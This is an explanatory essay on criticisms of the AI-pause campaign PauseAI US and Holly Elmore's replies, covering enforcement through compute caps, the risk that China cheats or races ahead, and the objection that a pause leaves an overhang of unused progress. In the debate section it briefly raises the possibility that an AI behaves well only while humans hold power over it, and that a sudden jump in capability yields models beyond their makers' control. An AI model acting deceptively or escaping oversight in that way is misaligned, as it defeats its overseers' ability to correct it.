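# Criticisms of PauseAI US and of pausing AI, and how PauseAI US replies

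## What does PauseAI US ask for, and who objects to it?

PauseAI US is an American campaign group that wants governments to agree to a treaty halting the development of more powerful artificial intelligence until it is safe to continue. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, founded and runs the group. Its members protest outside AI companies, lobby Congress and organise local groups around the country. Some critics think a pause would be impossible or harmful. Others want a pause but object to the way Elmore campaigns for it.

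A few companies train ever more capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. Supporters of a pause believe that research on making these systems do what people intend, called alignment, has fallen far behind. They fear that a company will build something smarter than humans before anyone knows how to control it, and that humanity could die out as a result. PauseAI US cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers that, by its reading, put the chance of extinction at one in six. Elmore says a pause would also hold back lesser harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. According to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026), the US Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed came out in favour of a pause in September.

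### From the open letter to a campaign

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Thousands of scientists, business people and public figures signed it, asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

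Elmore was then studying wild animal welfare at a think tank, Rethink Priorities. She had spent about a decade in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and had heard the arguments about AI risk there without working on them. In a podcast interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says people in AI safety had always assumed that the public could not grasp the issue and that politicians would think them crazy for raising it. But in the week after the letter, YouGov polled American adults and found 58 to 61 percent in favour of a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 percent. Elmore concluded that the Overton window, the range of policies open to serious discussion, had shifted, and she expected her colleagues to act on this. They were less keen than she had hoped,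 so she began campaigning herself.

Elmore's years around animal advocacy shaped the plan. Animal charities negotiate with food companies while other activists, and sometimes the same charities, shame those companies in public. Elmore calls the first kind of work the inside game and the second the outside game, and thinks each makes the other more effective. In 2023, she saw AI safety as almost entirely an inside game, in which people took jobs at AI companies or sought quiet influence in government. On the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page, she writes that after the letter she saw an approach "that wasn't being tried".

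### The demand

Elmore asks for much more than the letter's signatories did. In the interview she defines a pause as "an indefinite global pause on the development of more advanced AI". All countries would stop together, rather than one country or company pausing while its rivals carry on. Ideally, she says, the United Nations would broker a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The pause would cover only frontier development, meaning training runs that use significantly more resources than those behind existing models. PauseAI US proposes to set a threshold for compute, the computing power used in training, and to have governments regulate the chips that supply it. People could keep using systems below the threshold. The group's short statement of the proposal gives no figure for the threshold.

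The largest difference between PauseAI US's proposal and the letter is that the proposal has no end date, while the letter asked for a six-month pause. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that the organisers of a debate on pausing could not find a participant to defend the letter's version, though many participants had signed it. Most expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the halt might have changed nothing, or made things worse if rivals had caught up or unused computing power had piled up by the time it ended.

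An indefinite pause avoids that problem but raises the question of how it would end. The group usually says the pause should last "until it is safe to proceed". The Future of Life Institute profile adds a political condition, that representative oversight of AI must also be in place. Elmore accepts that neither condition may ever be met. She told The Inside View that she would stop campaigning if safety were solved, but that if fifty years of research brought no assurance, people might have to decide not to build the technology at all. She asked Alexander to list her among the supporters of a total stop, though she prefers the word "pause" for herself. Her proposal is therefore stronger than that word suggests, because the halt could become permanent, and critics who attack it on that ground have not misread her.

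Matthew Barnett objected in 2023 that a pause could become permanent. He pointed to moratoria that began as temporary measures and never ended, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts this would happen with AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, and that those who would keep AI going for fear of never restarting it put too little trust in the judgment of later generations. Her reply is strongest where the benefits of AI are obvious to everyone, and weaker against Barnett's examples, where voters and officials grew used to the ban.

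### Who has to prove what

The demand rests on an argument about the burden of proof. Elmore says AI companies may now go ahead until somebody shows that their product is too dangerous, and she wants them to show that it is safe before they build it. Many people in technology assume a right to build unless there is an overwhelming reason to stop them. Elmore thinks that reason already exists, and that governments should halt the work first and investigate afterwards. US agencies must assess the environmental effects of certain construction projects in advance, and she cites an estimate that an assessment takes 3.4 years on average. She would consider a delay of that length a gain for AI.

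Elmore also uses this argument to explain why a pause shouldn't wait. Some people who fear AI would rather stop just short of the dangerous point, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones. Elmore compares this to braking right before a cliff. She told The Inside View that anyone who knew where the edge was would already have solved much of the problem. If developers carry the burden of proof, nobody else has to identify the dangerous point.

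Her position is weaker on what would count as proof, because she gives no test that a company could pass. If no test exists, the burden of proof works as a ban. Alexander's comparison with drug approval shows that even a strict standard that some can meet does harm. The medicines regulators approve are mostly safe and effective, but few get through, and he estimates that hundreds of thousands of people die because of the delays. He suggests that someone who expects AI to bring little worse than spam should reject such a standard, while someone who expects extinction might accept it. So the burden-of-proof argument persuades mainly people who already rate the danger highly.

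Critics have also complained that the demand is too vague to enact. Elmore answers that legislatures rewrite whatever advocates hand them, so advocates should state the outcome they want, show that the public wants it too, and leave the mechanism to policy specialists. Elmore also argues that a short demand is more likely to keep its purpose when others rewrite it. Officials could use "regulate AI" to justify almost anything, whereas a garbled version of "pause AI" would still slow things down. This is a fair account of how campaigns usually work, but anyone who doubts that a pause could be enforced must look beyond the slogan for a scheme to examine.

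### What the group does

About 25 people joined Elmore's first protest, held at Meta's building in San Francisco, against the company's practice of letting anyone download its language models. Her second, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven protests around the world before the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit.

Lobbying has since become a large part of the work. In 2026 the group held PauseCon, a conference in Washington where it trained volunteers and sent them to meet congressional staff. One participant, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that also wants AI development halted, described it in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. The organising director had arranged meetings for at least sixty people. The volunteers asked each office to support a treaty and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a compromise, they asked for support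 for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Elmore urged "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in her talk, but the lobbying workshop taught polite conversation. The participant agreed with the group's platform more than its online reputation had suggested.

On its fundraising page, PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. About 500 of the calls opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The proposal failed, though nobody knows how much the calls contributed. The group also reports founding over 50 local groups in 25 states. The figure given at PauseCon was about 30, possibly because some of the groups it founded are no longer active. The target given there was roughly 75 by the end of the year.

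PauseAI US does all this with very little money. Around the start of 2026, Elmore said it had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, and set out to raise $1 million during the year. In May, the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) grant page listed an award of $200,000. Small budgets are normal for grassroots AI safety groups. Gates (2026), who used to run one, writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that they have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field.

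PauseAI US expects most of its good effect to come from moving the Overton window, so that milder safety laws become easier to pass. Part of its case therefore still holds even if the treaty is out of reach. The objection that its campaigning repels the public or its allies is broader, because it would weaken the case for both the treaty and the milder laws.

### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

People confuse three organisations with similar names, which has sometimes harmed Elmore. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and Maxime Fournes now leads it. It coordinates national groups in more than a dozen countries. PauseAI US is a separate American charity with its own leadership and funds. PauseAI still listed PauseAI US among its national organisations in early 2026, but publicly withdrew its endorsement of the group later that year.

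Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both taken part in PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024 after Elmore refused to allow the civil disobedience they wanted. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, an article for Fortune. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI US requires its volunteers to be nonviolent and obey the law, and says it has never worked with Stop AI.

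The distinctions mattered in April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man accused of the attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Elmore told reporters that the server was global and separate from her group's own channels, and that the man had held no role. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that talk of imminent extinction can still radicalise anxious young followers. Elmore's reply was about membership and did not address that charge.

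### The critics

Many of the arguments about pausing first appeared together in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Every participant thought AI was dangerous, and some thought it might destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one could work, and whether it would help. Elmore argued for taking the argument to the public. Three years later, the same questions still divide people who worry about AI. Grace reports that many people around her still fear over-regulation and consider public involvement dangerous.

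Some of Elmore's critics share her goal. She says some run organisations that privately favour a pause, and that they fear her attacks on AI companies will damage their own relations with those companies. Others object to her moral judgments of people who work at AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also wants AI development shut down, but he wrote in the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" with her group, though he declined to endorse all of PauseAI's reasons for the disendorsement.

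A second group of critics would pause later or only under certain conditions. Supporters of what Alexander calls a surgical pause would have the leading companies pause just before AI becomes dangerous and use their lead over rivals for safety work. David Manheim proposed halting frontier development only until governments had set up an agency to vet new models, much as drug regulators vet medicines. Alexander favours short, carefully designed pauses because he also fears a future without AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance that a world without AI would face catastrophe or steep decline within a century at more than 50 percent. Anyone who accepts estimates like these has reason to oppose a pause with no end date, even if governments enforced it well.

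The remaining critics reject a pause outright. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that alignment was going fairly well, since companies had taught language models to behave as asked, and that researchers needed advanced models to keep making progress. Others answered that a model might behave well only while humans had power over it, and the participants never settled the point. Much of the disagreement over pausing depends on this question, because anyone who expects alignment to succeed at the present pace sees little to gain from stopping. Belrose also predicted that under a pause the least cautious researchers would move to countries that had not agreed to it, secret laboratories would rent computing power abroad, and enforcement would grow harder each year as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

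## Could a pause be agreed and enforced, or would it hand the lead to China?

Critics who call a pause infeasible make four claims: no government will want one, nobody could enforce one, China would refuse to join, and China would sign and then cheat. Political support for slowing AI has grown since 2023, although the US president still opposes it. Enforcement looks possible with present technology, but it would have serious downsides and gets harder every year. The claims about China are the hardest to answer, and Elmore has made them harder by saying America should pause even if China does not.

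### Would any government want a pause?

The 2023 polls persuaded Elmore that most Americans favoured a pause, and the public is still uneasy about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

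People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it, so these polls cannot show that support for a pause has grown. But they cast doubt on the idea that voters would put the race with China first. In polling reported by Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

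Some politicians now go almost as far as Elmore. Abdul El-Sayed backed a pause while running for the Senate. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Their bill would also halt the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January, but President Trump could veto a bill, and he argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. For now, the critics are right that the US government, whose consent matters most, would not agree to a pause.

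Elmore replies that the campaign can do good even if no pause ever comes. Legislators bargain down from modest rules when those are the loudest demand. She argues that a demand for a complete halt instead leads them to compare new rules with not building the technology at all, which makes a strict licensing system look moderate. In 2023 she predicted that this would make licensing more realistic.

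Congress has since moved in that direction. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of them would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, the kind of licensing Elmore had in mind. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a pause, because officials could limit how fast a company's models improve or what resources go into them. Most of its provisions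 would take effect after 18 months.

These bills fit Elmore's prediction, but nobody has shown that protests produced them. Over the same period, the heads of several AI companies also asked for regulation, and their warnings probably influenced Congress more than those of a group with three staff.

Elmore also worried that seeking public attention might make AI a partisan issue. In 2023 she imagined Trump announcing that he wanted to "Pause AI", and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. Instead, Trump opposes a slowdown, and the boldest bill comes from the left. But the parties have not divided cleanly. Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Ortutay and Sanders found concern about the pace of AI among both Democrats and Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who announced its outline with two Democrats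 in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Elmore's remedy was a coalition too broad to be identified with one party, and that still looks possible.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Elmore argues that governments could enforce a pause by tracking chips, much as they control nuclear weapons by tracking a scarce material. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised processors, Nvidia has a near monopoly on them, and few companies can afford enough. She makes the nuclear comparison in an early 2024 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, and admits its limits. Better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips. Outsiders also find it harder to tell who is developing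 AI than who is building a bomb, so a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation might be too weak.

PauseAI US leaves the mechanism to specialists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty in which the United States and China would take the lead together and press other countries to join. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow, and PauseAI's own proposal sets a limit ten times higher than the treaty's.

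To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need to be on site to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might do some of the checking.

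Watching chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and informants. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to verify, since a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

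Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's lead, might expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Because the chips would stay in use, a country that openly broke the treaty could quickly start a banned training run. The plan also depends on better AI requiring large training runs. If developers can get similar gains by letting a finished model compute for longer, or if models can do much of AI research themselves, governments would have to restrict how people use AI as well as how they train it. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues believed that the treaty would work if governments adopted it immediately. A year later Congress is considering a bill that would let officials stop companies from fully automating AI research, which suggests that conditions may not stay favourable.

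Export controls have already failed to stop some chips from reaching China. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted there through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known about it, Hashim and colleagues report. Treaty inspectors could search buildings instead of trusting the seller, but they would first have to find the chips that had already disappeared. A pause of a few years would therefore be much easier to enforce than the indefinite one Elmore wants.

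### Should the United States stop first?

Opponents often respond to proposals for a global pause as if America would pause alone. Scott Alexander mocks this habit in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue from March 2026. One speaker keeps proposing a deal with China that both sides could monitor, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and promises to criticise anyone who does.

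He is right about the main demand, but some campaigners do support a unilateral pause. PauseAI (2024) writes that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States. It then says a treaty is necessary because no country will give up its competitive advantage for long unless others do the same. A critic on the EA Forum asked Elmore whether this meant supporting a unilateral pause. She replied that everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do. Speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, she added that a unilateral pause would be safer than none, because rivals could no longer copy American research.

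In the Future of Life Institute interview, Elmore says "we should pause either way". She argues that if your neighbour is working on a bomb that could blow up, it makes no sense to start building one yourself. If America paused and China destroyed the world a year later, she says, Americans would have gained a year of life and would be foolish to regret that China had won.

The analogy is convincing if advanced AI is about equally likely to kill everyone whoever builds it. But her interviewer suggested that an American company might have a better chance of building a safe superintelligence, and that the United States could then prevent China from building a dangerous one. Elmore replied that justifications like this had caused the present situation. That may be true, but it does not show that the scenario is wrong. A person who finds the scenario plausible, or who fears Chinese domination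 more than extinction, can consistently support a global pause and oppose a unilateral one.

If the United States paused alone, it might also gain less than a year. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models are still some months behind the leading American ones. Chinese progress might slow once there was no new American work to copy, as Elmore expects, but China would by then have the most advanced AI in the world.

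### Would China agree, and would it keep its word?

Elmore has suggested that China is less eager to race than Americans assume. She told The Inside View in early 2024 that the Communist Party's need to control what chatbots say was holding back Chinese development, and that China might only be trying to keep up with the United States. If so, she said, an American offer to pause "would go a long way". She also said that she was no diplomat and did not know much about the subject. Chinese companies have since built models close to the frontier despite censorship. Their progress is weaker evidence of what the government would accept in a treaty, because a country that only wanted to keep up would also build such models.

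Chinese officials have given some encouragement. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety. Alexander adds that President Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about the risks, and that informal talks with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well. None of this commits China to stopping, and some people doubt its sincerity because it is behind and would gain from a pause. Alexander finds this hopeful, since the losing side has more reason to end a race. But America is ahead, so it has less to gain from a pause.

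Pausing first could also weaken America's bargaining position. One critic who works on export controls argues that China will agree to stop only if it expects to lose the race otherwise. On this view, the United States should keep its advantage in chips until a treaty is ready, then trade it for Chinese cooperation. Another participant in the discussion replied that America already has plenty of leverage over China, and that the problem is a lack of trust between the two countries, which chip restrictions make worse.

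The US has chosen to increase its leverage over China. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around earlier restrictions. The rule could therefore widen the American lead, but it is too early to tell whether it makes China more willing to negotiate.

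A conditional promise would avoid the choice between stopping first and waiting for the other side. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, wants company leaders, and then the American and Chinese governments, to promise to stop if the others do. Nobody would fall behind by making such a promise. Elmore could mean something similar when she says that America should be "willing to pause first", but by saying "either way" she commits herself to much more.

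Even if China signed a treaty and its government wanted to comply, it might fail. During a national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to ignore violations. China's leaders might also keep to the treaty only until the country could make its own advanced chips. Other governments have abandoned treaties that no longer suited them, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to pursue missile defence.

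Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will not trust each other. The United States and China would each check the other's compliance independently, so the treaty would not depend on honest local officials. China already accepts international inspections of its civilian nuclear industry. A secret project would still be possible. Scher and colleagues think governments probably had no large hidden data centres in 2025, but may build them as they grasp what superintelligence would mean for their power.

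Alexander concedes that secret cheating is a real concern, but believes monitoring data centres would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been. This comparison leaves out how much more damage a single violation could do. Hiding a few extra warheads changes the balance of power slightly, whereas campaigners for a pause believe a single superintelligence could end or dominate the world. The more seriously someone takes that danger, the more they would value a treaty, but the less they could tolerate even one undetected violation.

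### Can AI companies slow down by themselves?

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in the autumn of 2026, which shows that a leading company can stop for a short time. But OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and it did not need anyone else's agreement. The pause is little evidence of whether a company would accept outside inspection, or stay stopped for years while its rivals advanced.

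Anthropic has called for a way to pause, but its lobbying gives reason for caution. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder.

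On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to an agreement between rivals, in which companies would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

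The exchange shows that two competitors are willing to discuss a common limit but do not yet agree on what to measure. Scher and colleagues propose a limit on training operations, which would be easier to check. However, governments would have to keep lowering it, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

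## Would a pause lead to a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI?

Even a pause that every country obeyed could lead to a sudden and dangerous jump in AI. Companies would stop training more powerful models, but chips would keep improving and researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to use them. When the pause ended, developers could use years of these improvements at once. Critics call this unused potential an overhang, and Elmore told The Inside View that one form of it is "the most serious technical objection to a pause". The size of the jump would depend on how much progress continued during the pause and how the pause ended.

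### The overhang argument

Scott Alexander set out the argument in his Astral Codex Ten summary of the 2023 debate. AI improves as developers train it on more powerful hardware and researchers find better training methods. He thought a short pause would slow the research slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, but would not slow hardware at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to build models that used all the hardware progress they had missed. AI would then jump to a level it would otherwise have reached in small steps. Small steps seem safer because developers can find and fix faults in simpler systems before building stronger ones.

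Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to sudden jumps in capability. Developers watch how a model behaves, correct it and try again, and they can use well-tested models to help check slightly stronger ones. After a sudden jump, the new model might be far cleverer than its makers and all the models they trust. Belrose therefore thinks a pause that caused such a jump could do more harm than the extra research time did good.

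She also says that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and that at this rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Existing models would improve during a pause, because cheaper computing would let them generate and check more answers before replying. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms also make models about three times cheaper to run each year.

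At Belrose's rate, however, the increase over a two-year pause would be only about 1.7-fold. A large jump after a short pause would have to come mainly from better algorithms and much higher spending on each training run.

### How large could the jump be?

Researchers combine these sources of progress in a measure called effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the method.

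The figures in this example are invented. If chips and spending together multiply the computing power available for the largest training run by 4 each year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by 3, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A two-year pause that left those rates unchanged would allow a 144-fold jump when it ended. If the pause cut the rates to 1.3 and 1.5, effective compute could grow only 1.95-fold a year, and the jump would be about 3.8-fold.

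At the faster rates, developers end up where they would have been without a pause. At the slower rates, they make a small jump but still have only about 1/38 of the effective compute they would otherwise have had.

Governments could spread out either jump by raising the cap gradually. A cap on effective compute that doubled every six months would spread the 144-fold jump over about 3.6 years and the 3.8-fold jump over about one. These times assume that the effective compute available to developers stops growing while the cap rises. If it kept growing 1.95-fold a year, the smaller jump would take nearly two years. If it kept growing 12-fold a year, the cap would never catch up.

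### What Elmore replies

Elmore took the objection seriously in 2023. She worried most about algorithms, which she thought would be harder to regulate than hardware. If algorithms kept improving, the next large training run might unexpectedly produce a superintelligence that nobody could control, and she conceded that this could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She still favoured one because she expected it to allow time for safety research and for dealing with the overhang. For example, governments could control chip production more tightly or raise the training cap on a schedule, which Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had called a "moving bright line".

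Gradually raising the cap on computing power would replace one big jump with several small ones, but companies would train more capable models each time the cap rose. That would only slow AI development, while Elmore wants to halt it, which would require lowering the cap over time. Raising the cap gradually would therefore work better for ending a pause than for maintaining one. Belrose doubts that it would fully work even then, because the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than if there had been no pause, and she thinks politicians are unlikely to follow a carefully planned schedule.

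By early 2024 Elmore was less worried. On the Future of Life Institute podcast she called the objection "pretty overblown", because the people who raise it assume chipmakers and researchers would carry on as before. She argued that data centres are by far the biggest users of these chips, so manufacturers would make fewer and be unlikely to stockpile them for long. Engineers would take other jobs, and some might never come back. When her interviewer suggested gamers and cryptocurrency miners would keep buying chips, she answered that they could not replace the lost demand. She was less sure about algorithms and said she was no expert on them.

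She also saw the overhang as a reason to pause early, while AI was still well short of being dangerous. A 3.8-fold jump is harmless if dangerous AI needs 100 times today's effective compute, but disastrous if it needs only three times as much.

### Would demand for chips fall?

Elmore's prediction about chips looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because companies need so many chips to run models they have already trained. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Likely uses of the rest include recommending posts and advertisements, generating images and running openly available language models. The five developers also use part of their share to answer customers' requests, which they could keep doing during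 a halt to frontier training.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for running models is growing roughly tenfold a year while capacity is growing 3.4-fold, although the demand figure is rough. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* (2026) reports that customers were still asking for more. Demand continued to exceed supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

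A pause would still reduce orders for chips, since companies are building some of their data centres because they expect AI to keep improving. Peter Barnett makes this point in *The Closing Window* (2026), but he also wants people to keep using existing models during a pause, so that it costs less and meets less opposition. PauseAI US would allow this too, but continued use would keep chip factories busy. The pause that Elmore discussed on the podcast would also exempt general work on hardware and software, though she said the campaign was not committed to that exemption.

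The slower hardware growth rate in the example, 1.3-fold a year, is roughly what better chips alone would provide if spending stayed flat. That rate now looks optimistically low, because companies that kept buying chips to serve their customers during a pause could switch many of them to training as soon as it ended.

### Would algorithms stop improving?

Nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving even now. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year if the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same. Epoch AI's Anson Ho also counts better data, and his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests the rate might be 60-fold. Over two years, gains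 at these rates would accumulate to about 2.6-fold, 100-fold and 3,600-fold. The highest rate may overstate the danger, because it measures how efficiently developers can match an existing level of ability, which is easier than surpassing the best model.

A cap on training might not slow this research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But he counted only the experiments in the original papers. Failed attempts and later tests on larger models would add to the computing power needed, though researchers under a cap would probably learn to waste less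 of it.

Ho gives a reason to think a cap would matter more. Some algorithms bring bigger gains when developers use more computing power. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If much past progress came from scaling up a few such algorithms, a cap would slow progress. This only partly supports Elmore's argument, because researchers might discover such an algorithm during the pause and learn how powerful it was only after the pause, when someone used it in a large training run.

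Elmore's point about engineers leaving is also weaker than it was. Companies are racing to automate AI research, and Barnett warns that if they succeed, restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less. Models that were still legal to run might then do the work of the engineers who had left. Elmore acknowledged to The Inside View that a pause law should provide for monitoring algorithms, even though this is harder than monitoring chips.

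### Has an overhang happened before?

On the podcast, Elmore cited AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), in which Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology and rapid catch-up followed. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during that time, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend.

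Heninger suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Investors and talented students also lose interest in a banned technology, and its suppliers lose a customer. Heninger still considers an AI overhang plausible, but thinks progress would more likely resume at its old pace or more slowly.

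Heninger's one near-example is less reassuring than the overall result. Jet engines kept improving because airlines and air forces wanted them, and record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market. He expected AI to be different because AI developers buy so many of the chips. But if the public keeps using existing models, chips could continue improving during a pause, much as jet engines did.

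### How would the pause end?

Overhang is most dangerous when a pause ends suddenly, and AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) lists sudden expiry as a factor that matters. Companies could prepare for the end of a six-month pause because they would know the date. Elmore's pause would end only when developers could show that it was safe to continue. That would make a jump less frightening, although safety methods tested on older models would still have to work on much stronger ones.

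The greater risk is that the pause would collapse before anyone was ready. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that an indefinite pause would either break down and release the overhang, or need ever harsher international pressure to continue. The longer it lasted, the more a government would gain by leaving and the further a secret project could leap. Elmore accepts part of this, and told The Inside View that enforcers would have to be very careful to stop anyone from gathering enough chips to exploit the better algorithms.

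### Should a pause wait for better models?

Critics who would pause later want researchers to have more advanced models to study first. Belrose, who opposes any pause, supports this point with history. She argues that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and their years of theory produced little. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models.

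Alexander explains that supporters of a surgical pause would choose both its timing and its length carefully, basing the length on the West's lead. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly less than two years and still stay ahead. He admits that nobody may know when the danger is near or how long the lead is, and says supporters advise caution about both.

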